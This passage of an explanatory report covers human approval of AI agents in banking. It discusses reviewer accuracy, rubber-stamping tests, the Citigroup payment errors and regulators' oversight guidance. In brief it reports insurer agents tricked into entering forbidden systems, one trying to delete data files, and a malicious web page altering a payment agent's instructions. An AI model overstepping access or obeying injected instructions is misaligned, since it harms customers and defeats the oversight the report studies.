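AI can also help human reviewers work more accurately and quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that pointed reviewers to the relevant passages in debt cases where a creditor asks to win because the defendant hasn't responded. The work resembles checking a loan file, since reviewers must confirm details such as whether the person agreed to the debt and who now owns it. With the assistant, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and reviews took 24% to 34% less time.

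One likely reason is that the citations made it easier to check the original documents. A bank could do the same by showing the supplier's account number on file next to the one on the invoice, with a link to each source.

### Showing reviewers the confidence score

A bank could also show analysts the agent's confidence score, so they spend more time on doubtful cases. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared people's decisions before and after adding such a display. When people could see the score, they followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Asking them to reflect on their own confidence made little difference.

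People can learn to interpret a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants watched colored dots for a second, then saw an AI's confidence score and its answer about which color was most common. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Their judgments improved with practice when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Bank analysts rarely get such quick feedback, because a fraudulent transaction they approve may not be discovered for weeks.

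In other studies, the confidence score had little effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer in a question-answering task. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the confidence score for each prediction barely affected people's trust, while the model's overall accuracy affected it more. An analyst who responds the same way might trust an agent that has been right 99% of the time, even on a payment it scored at 60%.

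The same paper adjusted calibrated scores using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, and found that people made better decisions with the adjusted scores. A bank that tried this would need to keep both scores, showing the adjusted one to the analyst and using the calibrated one for the gate.

More information can also make people overconfident. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that an AI was right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every answer. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate (48.8%).

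Time pressure makes these problems harder to fix. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) reports on experts who were asked to work quickly with a language model. When the model was wrong, the experts were right at most 28% of the time. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in at least 80% of cases.

The bank should probably decide whether to show the score based on why the case needs review. If a payment's score fell below a threshold, the low score is a reason for the analyst to look carefully. If the payment needs review under a consequence-based gate because of its size, a score of 99.5% may make the check seem pointless. The bank could hide the score in that case, at least until the analyst has recorded a decision.

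### Two errors at Citigroup

In 2020 and 2024, Citigroup staff approved payments that were wrong by enormous amounts. People entered both payments, but the approval steps resemble those a bank might use for an AI agent.

#### The Revlon payment

Citibank collected payments from the cosmetics company Revlon on a $1.8 billion loan and passed them to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, it meant to send the lenders some interest, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2d Cir. 2022).

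The easiest way to make the payment in Citibank's software, Flexcube, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff would then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. Flexcube sent payments to outside parties unless somebody overrode that default.

Citibank required three people to approve the transaction. One employee entered it, a second checked it, and a senior manager in Delaware gave final approval. All three believed that changing one field would keep the principal inside the bank, but the software required changes to three fields. So Citibank wired the lenders the full principal from its own money, three years before it was due.

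Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned roughly $385 million, according to Fox Business' *Judge lets Revlon lenders keep Citi's botched $500M payment*. Managers acting for ten others kept about $500 million. Revlon was in deep financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so the managers had a strong reason to keep the money.

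In 2021, a trial judge ruled that the managers could keep the money, because New York law sometimes protects a creditor who receives money by mistake in payment of a real debt. The Second Circuit overturned the decision in September 2022 because the managers had notice of the mistake and the debt wasn't yet due. By December, after more than two years of litigation, they had returned about three quarters of the disputed money (Insurance Journal, 2022). All ten had signed an agreement to return it (Bloomberg, 2022), and the judge dismissed the case.

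#### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, traces the error to four small payments for an account in Brazil. A sanctions check had blocked the payments in March. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its systems.

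Citigroup's technology team told an employee to enter the payments by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but didn't. A second employee, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error, and the credit went through the next business day.

A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes later. The bank reversed the credit within hours, and no money left Citigroup. The bank told CBS News that a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed" and that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving (*Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*).

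#### What review and reversibility did

Approvers missed the error in both cases, and another approver might not have helped. In the Revlon case, three people shared the same misunderstanding of the software. A screen that showed "$894 million will leave the bank" might have alerted them, because it would have shown the consequence rather than the settings. In the 2024 case, the second employee could have retyped the amount from the original instruction without seeing the first entry, and the software could have compared the two.

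The bank found the Revlon error within a day and the $81 trillion error within 90 minutes. The $81 trillion was an entry between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts, so the bank could reverse it on its own. The Revlon money was already in other people's accounts. Citibank quickly recovered about 43% of it but had to go to court for the rest. The Irish Times links the Revlon mistake to the chief executive's departure, large fines and orders from regulators to fix the bank's systems.

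These cases don't show how often review fails, because errors that reviewers catch rarely make the news. Citigroup internally counted 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive figures for the industry.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

Review also depends on how much time analysts have. Suppose the bank in the earlier alert example receives 10,000 alerts every day and its model makes the wrong proposal on 500 of them. At a 95% confidence threshold, it sends 2,500 to analysts. If a careful review takes six minutes and each analyst can spend six hours a day on reviews, the bank needs 42 analysts:

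2,500 × 6 minutes ÷ 360 minutes = 41.7

If the bank raises the confidence threshold to 99%, it sends 5,000 alerts for review and needs 84 analysts. A fraud team would call this lowering the alert threshold, because the chance of error needed to trigger a review falls from 5% to 1%. If the bank doesn't hire anyone, each alert gets only three minutes. The table is based on the assumption that analysts catch fewer errors when they have less time.

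| Confidence threshold | Alerts reviewed | Errors among them | Minutes per alert | Assumed catch rate | Errors caught | Share of all 500 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,500 | 330 | 10 | 88% | 290 | 58% |
| 95% | 2,500 | 405 | 6 | 80% | 324 | 65% |
| 99% | 5,000 | 480 | 3 | 55% | 264 | 53% |

Doubling the number of reviews means analysts catch 60 fewer errors. The bank would benefit from the 99% threshold only if analysts still caught at least 67.5% of errors with half the time per review. It can check this by testing analysts at both speeds before changing the threshold.

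The bank also needs some spare capacity. Its 42 analysts can review 2,520 alerts a day, only 20 more than usually arrive. If 3,500 arrive in one day, 980 are left over, and clearing them takes 49 days. With 50 analysts, only 500 would be left over, and the bank could clear them the next day. A bank that plans only for the average day will often have a backlog, and managers may respond by telling analysts to work faster.

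### Measuring whether review is real

A bank's software can record that a reviewer approved every payment without showing whether the reviewer read any of them. Hsu and colleagues suggest examining how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject what the agent proposes. JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, similarly recommends looking at patterns of approval, modification, escalation and override to detect rubber-stamping.

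Each measure can mislead when used alone.

| Measure | Possible warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | Analysts approve a ten-page file in five seconds | They read the file before opening the approval screen |
| Edit rate | Analysts almost never change a draft | The drafts are good |
| Rejection rate | Analysts reject far fewer proposals than are wrong | The agent has improved since the bank last measured its errors |

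The rejection rate is more informative if the bank knows roughly how many proposals are wrong. Suppose a later audit finds that 50 of 10,000 proposals contained errors, but the analysts had rejected only 12. Even if every rejection was correct, the analysts caught only 24% of the errors.

#### Inserted errors

A more direct test is to insert errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Hsu and colleagues call this habituation testing. The bank adds proposals that are clearly wrong but harmless, and its software blocks any that a reviewer approves. For the supplier agent, the inserted errors might include a duplicate invoice or an account number with two digits swapped.

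The bank needs enough tests to estimate the reviewers' catch rate with reasonable precision. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 inserted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. If the bank inserts one error per 100 reviews, it would get 100 results from the whole team of 42 in about four days, but would need about 167 working days to get 100 results for one analyst.

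Inserted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common. If 0.5% of real proposals are wrong, inserting another 1% roughly triples the error rate. But if the bank tests for one week and then stops, the results can look too good, because reviewers may be less alert after the test ends. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the inserted errors, and the bank can insert only the kinds of error it has thought of.

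#### Classifying an agent by its approvers' behavior

Hsu and colleagues would use this evidence to decide how autonomous an agent really is. They argue that an agent belongs in T2, where a person approves every material action, only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject its proposals. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent belongs one tier higher, in T3, even if its settings require approval.

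The supplier agent's gate requires a second approval for the $2 million wire, but if the approvers never look at the invoice, the agent is in effect sending wires alone. The bank would then have to justify that level of autonomy or fix the approval process. Hsu and colleagues say that only the bank's own approval logs can show whether this is happening, so even an outside assessor would need them.

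A bank could manipulate some of these measures by telling staff to wait 60 seconds before each approval and reject a few payments at random. Detection rates for inserted errors are harder to fake, because reviewers have to identify the payments that contain the errors. The standard could also penalize an excellent agent whose proposals rarely need changes. Inserted errors help with this problem too, by showing whether reviewers would notice if the agent made a mistake.

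For a T3 agent, Hsu and colleagues would instead test the handoff by measuring whether the agent asks for help at the right time, how long a person takes to respond and gain control, and what the agent does while it waits.

### When software limits are safer than approval

If reviewers approve almost everything, a bank may be safer without them. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed T4 agent, which acts without approval inside limits that software enforces, may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on an unreliable reviewer. Suppose the supplier agent can pay only established accounts, up to $5,000 at a time and $100,000 a day. Even if every payment is wrong, the bank loses at most $100,000 that day. An agent without such limits could lose $2 million on a single payment that a tired analyst approves.

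Reviewers who miss most errors also make automation relatively cheaper. Deng gives a formula for comparing partial automation with reviewing every case. If *d* is the share of frauds that reviewers catch, the gain from automation is:

review costs saved − *d* × fraud approved automatically + (1 − *d*) × fraud blocked automatically − cost of blocking genuine payments

Automatically approving fraud costs the bank only the share *d* that reviewers would have caught. Suppose automation saves $150,000 in review costs, approves $300,000 of fraud, blocks $100,000 of fraud and causes $10,000 of inconvenience to genuine customers. Automation then leaves the bank $80,000 worse off if reviewers catch 80% of fraud, but $160,000 better off if they catch only 20%. The two approaches are equal when reviewers catch 60%.

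Limits make the most sense for small, frequent payments. A $5,000 limit can't help the bank decide whether to pay a $2 million invoice, because the bank still needs a way to pay invoices that large. Limits also protect only against dangers the bank anticipated. Even poor review of a $2 million wire is worth far more than the $20 it costs.

The bank can also use both, as JPMorganChase recommends in its response. The company calls human review an important safeguard for irreversible actions but says other controls are necessary because review has practical limits.

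For the remaining large wires, the bank can make it harder for people to approve by reflex. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to engage with its explanation before deciding. The person who approves the supplier agent's wires could call the supplier on a number the bank already has and type in the account number the supplier gives. The software would release the wire only if that number matched the one on the payment.

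## What regulators ask and what banks do

Financial regulators' publications on when an AI agent needs a person's approval are mostly guidance, which banks don't have to follow. Binding laws tend to protect the people a decision affects, whatever technology the bank used. Banks and their trade associations have also made proposals, which have no legal force.

The documents also differ on when an action should go to a person. The trigger may be a low confidence score, a large payment, an outcome that is serious or hard to reverse, or a particular use of AI, such as lending.

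### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board published a consultation report in June 2026 and the final version on October 15. The final report recommends 12 voluntary practices and does not set an international standard, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Large firms and firms that use AI in critical functions may need stronger safeguards.

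One of the practices covers human oversight. The consultation report listed six forms it can take, which the table applies to the supplier agent.

| Form of oversight | What people do | Example for the supplier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Staff approve each payment |
| AI-in-the-loop | Oversee the system with help from other AI | A second system alerts staff to unusual invoices |
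| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Staff see only the payments with low confidence scores |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the system has | A manager sets a daily payment limit |
| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the system | Staff cut off the agent's access to payments |
| Contestability | Hear appeals from the people affected | A supplier challenges a hold on its invoice |

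The consultation report's confidence trigger is part of human-on-the-loop oversight. For agents that carry out transactions, especially with customers' money, the report suggested a value trigger, under which one or two people approve any transaction above an amount the firm chooses. It also suggested restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that an agent could prepare a wire transfer but a person would send it.

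A value trigger is easy to check, and the more a criminal tries to steal, the more likely a review becomes. But the trigger misses harmful actions that involve no sum of money, such as emailing a customer's file to the wrong company. An agent can also stay below the limit by splitting a payment, unless the bank adds the parts together.

A global financial watchdog says in its final report that more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Triggers that used only confidence scores would be hard to call risk-based, because risk depends on the size of a loss as well as its probability.

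#### Why "synthetic employees" disappeared

The consultation report suggested adapting a firm's human resources controls to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". JPMorganChase objected to the phrase in its July response. It wanted firms to focus on what they need in order to trace an agent's actions and hold somebody accountable for them.

The final report dropped the phrase and warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It also warned that new tools or prompts can change an agent's behavior, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

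The difference affects how a bank sets approval limits. A manager might reasonably raise an employee's payment limit after a year of good work. Doing the same for an agent would be a mistake if the bank had replaced the agent's model the week before, because the good record came from the old model.

Agents can also fail in ways that an approval trigger doesn't catch. DIGIT describes a case study in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found they could be tricked into trying to enter systems they weren't allowed to use. One tried to delete data files. The insurer would need access controls to stop such attempts.

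### The United States

In April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that banks had used since 2011 to manage the risks of their models. The new guidance, SR 26-2, appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. It still covers other AI models, such as a classifier that scores payments for fraud. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

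Under these exclusions, the guidance covers only some of the software behind a single supplier payment. It covers the fraud classifier, but not the list of blocked accounts or the language model that reads the invoice and plans the payment. A review cut-off that the bank calculates from error rates and losses is harder to classify because it rests on an economic theory. The regulators expect the bank's own risk management to determine the controls for anything outside the guidance.

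For the models it covers, SR 26-2 supports several of the checks a confidence threshold needs. Banks compare a model's outputs with what happened later and consider recalibrating the model if the gap is too wide. They normally validate a model before its first use and review it again if they want to use it for a new purpose. The guidance also recognizes that a sound model can be risky if a bank misuses it, for example by treating a score for whether an invoice was read correctly as a score for whether to pay it.

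SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. Other laws still apply. For instance, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific reasons or explain how to request them, even if an AI model made the decision.

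#### A framework for bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was one of the three regulators behind SR 26-2. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin accompanying the guidance, the OCC said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

On November 4, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term from an October executive order, but the framework applies to ordinary systems banks use today. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

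Under this framework, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors that examiners may consider:

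- whether the bank can reverse the action
- how it could affect customers, finances, compliance or operations
- how much autonomy and access the system has
- how sensitive its data is
- whether the bank can explain or trace its outputs
- whether the bank built it or bought it

This list does not include the model's confidence. The framework also gives four risk tiers as examples, but it has no required scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier.

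Greenberg Traurig expects examiners to pay closer attention to payment agents, instant credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds. Releasing a hold may let a criminal take money that the hold was keeping in the bank, a risk that is easy to overlook because the release can look like routine administration. A gate should therefore be able to treat placing and releasing a hold differently, even if the agent uses the same tool for both.

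The framework also considers whether people can realistically intervene. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), reviewers need enough information, the authority to act and a practical ability to do so. For example, an analyst who sees a payment's amount but not the invoice lacks enough information, and one who has to clear a payment every ten seconds probably can't intervene in practice.

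According to *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* in the National Law Review, banks should also consider how they would suspend an AI system or reverse a harmful action, and keep records that let them reconstruct what happened.

In *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown describes the framework as the first from a federal bank regulator to deal specifically with AI, and notes that the OCC mostly wrote about what banks "may" or "could" do. The framework adds no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Even so, knowing what examiners may ask gives banks a good reason to prepare answers.

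#### Brokerage firms

Many large banks own brokerage firms, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees. FINRA's 2026 oversight report warns that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that their many steps can be hard to audit. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a person involved and how to track and restrict agents' actions. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's binding rules on supervising a brokerage business apply whether or not the firm uses AI.

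### The United Kingdom

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on October 19, 2026. It expects firms to apply existing rules to AI and didn't propose new ones, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The existing rules include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work toward good outcomes for retail customers.

The examples are illustrative. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the FCA publication contains 20 short case studies and covers both tools from outside suppliers and tools that only support staff decisions. A bank therefore can't ignore it just because a person makes the final decision.

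*FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) describes a firm that keeps an up-to-date list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable. Its chatbot uses this list, rather than confidence or value, to identify people who may need a human adviser. For example, a customer who mentions a recent bereavement while asking about closing an account may be better off talking to a person, even if the chatbot is 99% sure of the right answer.

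The FCA also wants human oversight to be more than a formality. It found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so there was no clear way to raise problems when they emerged. A routing system would have the same weakness if it sent risky payments to a queue that no team was responsible for checking.

In the FCA's view, agents need "continuous, conditional assurance". This could mean that a bank keeps testing an agent and lets it act alone only while it meets certain conditions. If the supplier agent's model changed, for example, the bank could send all the agent's payments to staff until the new version had passed its tests. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report includes a similar idea, in which a system with poor results can be put under closer human oversight or restricted to lower-risk work.

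According to The Paypers, the FCA expects firms to report significant AI failures and near misses. It also plans to develop a framework for AI agents that covers their identity, the authority people give them, accountability and how they carry out transactions.

### The European Union

EU law's binding rules on human involvement depend on the type of decision. They protect a person applying for a loan much more than a bank about to send $2 million to the wrong supplier.

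#### The AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The category doesn't cover lending to companies.

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to allow people to oversee it effectively. They need to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and be able to stop the system or to ignore, override or reverse its output. The bank must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every credit decision, but calls for oversight that matches the system's risk, autonomy and context.

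These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for credit scoring to December 2, 2027.

#### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples.

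A lender can still fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, the applicant explicitly consents, or another law allows it. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The law therefore sometimes allows human review after the decision instead of before it.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court decided how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to credit scores. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, applicants could lose their protection whenever one company calculated the score and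 another acted on it.

The ruling makes it risky for a lender to rely on a person who approves whatever the score suggests. If the model gives an applicant a low score and an employee clicks "refuse" without considering anything else, the score has effectively decided the case. As with the supplier agent's approvers, an approval button isn't enough if people don't consider the case before clicking it.

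The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives firms more freedom to automate decisions. It allows most significant automated decisions as long as firms provide safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention. It treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. The rules are stricter for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health information.

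### Singapore

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on managing AI risk for all financial institutions. Firms would keep a list of their AI uses and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relied on it. They would have a 12-month transition period, starting when MAS issued the guidelines.

These ratings apply to a use of AI as a whole. The supplier agent would have one rating for all its work, so the bank would still need a gate to distinguish an internal note from a wire transfer.

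Singapore's SAFR framework, from July 2026, is also non-binding, but it works closer to the individual action because its checkpoints apply while an agent is running. A checkpoint just before a wire transfer is sent could catch an account number that had changed that morning, which testing before deployment would not reveal.

### What JPMorganChase proposes

JPMorganChase's response to the Financial Stability Board sets out eight practices for controlling agents, including defining when an agent must stop, ask for confirmation or hand over to a person. The bank would base these limits on an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact. Depending on the risk, a firm could prohibit the action, require approval from one or two people, or add other controls.

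The response also recommends checking an agent's authority when it tries to act, because its behavior may not be predictable. The bank would check whether the action fits the agent's approved purpose and whether someone gave it permission, without assuming that the user, a document or another agent is trustworthy. It would also record who authorized each important action, including when one agent passed a task to another.

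Banks also need to plan for failures. If the service that checks account numbers stops responding, the supplier agent should pause or hand the invoice to a person. If the agent kept retrying, it could pay the same invoice twice.

JPMorganChase's account is a proposal and doesn't show how its agents perform. The bank describes the controls as a framework it is building for more advanced future agents, and says that many of these practices are not yet used uniformly across the industry. Some of the controls also depend on information from AI suppliers, so the bank wants policymakers to set minimum standards for them.

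The bank also asks regulators not to require the same controls for every agent. The GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial markets, also opposes turning the Financial Stability Board's practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. Fixed rules could become outdated quickly. But banks also benefit from flexibility because it lets them choose cheaper controls, and it may make it harder for outsiders to tell whether those controls are strong enough.

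### How the triggers compare

The table compares these positions by applying them to the same actions. It assumes that the bank is in the EU and uses a 95% confidence threshold and a $10,000 limit on payments without approval. The percentages are confidence scores.

| Trigger | $2 million wire, 99.5% | $4,900 wire to a known supplier, 90% | Refusal of a personal loan, 99.5% | Customer's file emailed to another company, 99.5% |
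|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Runs | Goes to a person | Runs | Runs |
| High value | Goes to a person | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Serious or hard-to-reverse consequences | Goes to a person | Runs | Goes to a person | Goes to a person |
| EU rules on automated decisions about people | Not covered | Not covered | Human intervention must at least be available | Not covered |

The first two triggers come from the Financial Stability Board's consultation report, and the third is close to the approach of the OCC and JPMorganChase. The third trigger catches the most serious cases but misses the small wire. With a 10% chance of error, that wire has an expected loss of $490, so a $20 review is worthwhile. A bank therefore has a reason to keep a confidence threshold for actions that its consequence-based gate would let through.

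EU law protects the loan applicant however little a wrong refusal would cost the bank.

### Whether approval can keep up with agents

The Financial Stability Board says in a consultation report that monitoring AI agents' decisions in real time becomes impractical as their use grows, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. An agent may take hundreds of steps to reach a goal, and mistakes can happen before staff can intervene.

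Suppose a bank's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day, with 200 steps in each. If a person spent ten seconds on every step, the bank would need 93 people working six hours a day:

200,000 steps × 10 seconds ÷ 21,600 seconds = 92.6

Ten seconds is also too short for a proper check. If people instead spent six minutes checking only the step in each task that sends money, the bank would need 17 analysts. It would need fewer if it let small payments to known suppliers go through without human review.

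This approach works only if software controls the other 199 steps, since one of them could change the payment's account number. The Financial Stability Board accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, but says firms and individuals remain accountable for the result.

JPMorganChase also argues that effective oversight doesn't always require a person to intervene in real time. It considers occasional checks suitable for lower-risk systems and more continuous oversight suitable for higher-risk ones. Occasional checks make sense for internal notes but not for large wires.

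### Agents that work for customers

A bank can choose the model, tools and limits for its own agents, but a customer may use another company's agent to pay bills or find a better savings account. Some banks restricted the use of such agents in October 2026.

Banks have legitimate security concerns about outside agents. If an agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank can't see the customer's instructions or tell whether a malicious web page has changed them. The agent may also trigger false fraud alerts, because the bank's fraud model was trained on people's behavior. For example, the model could flag a payment made at 3 a.m. from a data center as theft. JPMorganChase recommends making it possible to distinguish agents' actions from those of people and ordinary software, which would also help with this problem.

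It can also be unclear who should pay for an agent's mistake. Under US rules on electronic transfers, a payment is generally authorized if it was made by someone to whom the customer gave the means to access the account, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Those rules were written with people in mind. If an agent misunderstands "pay the plumber" and sends $5,000 instead of $500, the customer, the bank and the agent's developer could each argue that one of the others is responsible.

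Terms that make the customer liable would protect the bank but weaken its incentive to stop bad payments. The customer may be unable to inspect the agent, while the bank can at least check the payee and limit the amount.

Banks also have a commercial reason to restrict these agents. Suppose a customer keeps $20,000 in an account that pays 0.1% interest, while another bank pays 4%. The customer earns $20 a year instead of $800. An agent that compared rates every week would soon move the money, and the first bank would have to replace a cheap deposit or pay more interest to keep it. Many customers now leave their money where it is because switching takes effort, but an agent would do that work for them.

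The details of a restriction can suggest which motive matters more. A bank mainly worried about security could let agents read balances and pay established payees up to a limit, and could ask the customer to confirm anything else. It could allow transfers to the customer's own account at another bank after checking the name on that account, since the customer could send the money back. A ban on all of these would be harder to justify by the risk of irreversible harm.

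### Weighing errors against the gains from automation

Banks have documented large gains from AI, including the time saved by the credit assistant and the drop in fraud losses at the bank whose agent writes fraud rules. HSBC and its supplier Google Cloud reported that an AI system for detecting money laundering found two to four times as much suspicious activity as the previous system, with 60% fewer alerts.

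These are the firms' own figures, and successful projects are more likely to become case studies. The gains could be valuable even if they were much smaller. If alerts fell by 60%, a bank that used to review 10,000 would review 4,000. At $20 per review, it would save $120,000, or it could keep the same staff and give them two and a half times as long for each alert.

But people still made the important decisions in all three cases, so the figures show the value of giving people better tools, not what a bank would gain by removing human approval.

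Removing the human approver may save little extra time. Suppose preparing a loan proposal used to take eight hours and now takes 15 minutes, and the approver needs 20 minutes to decide. The faster preparation saves 465 minutes, and removing the approver would save another 20. The bank gets 96% of the possible time savings while a person still approves each loan.

At $60 an hour, the approver's 20-minute review costs $20. If one in 200 proposals would lead to an avoidable loss of $50,000 and the approver catches 80% of them, the review saves an average of $200 per proposal, ten times its cost. For a $500 overdraft with the same error rate, the review would save only $2, so the bank should automate the decision if it can meet its legal duties to the customer.

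#### The risk of doing nothing

Avoiding AI also carries risks. According to the Financial Stability Board's consultation report, a firm without AI may be less able to monitor and manage risks such as fraud. PYMNTS quotes the final report's warning about "reduced competitiveness and diminished capacity to detect and manage cyber threats". The GFMA welcomed the recognition of this risk as a more balanced view.

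Suppose a bank loses $10 million to card fraud every six months. If an AI system could cut that by 20%, deploying it six months late would cost $2 million, as much as one mistaken wire from the supplier agent. A bank that rejected the system because AI makes errors would be ignoring the fraud losses it already has.

This is a strong argument for using AI to detect fraud and place temporary holds, where speed matters and staff can correct many of the mistakes, but a much weaker one for letting an agent send large wires alone. The fraud-rule agent only recommended changes, so the bank could reduce its losses without giving the agent power to move money.
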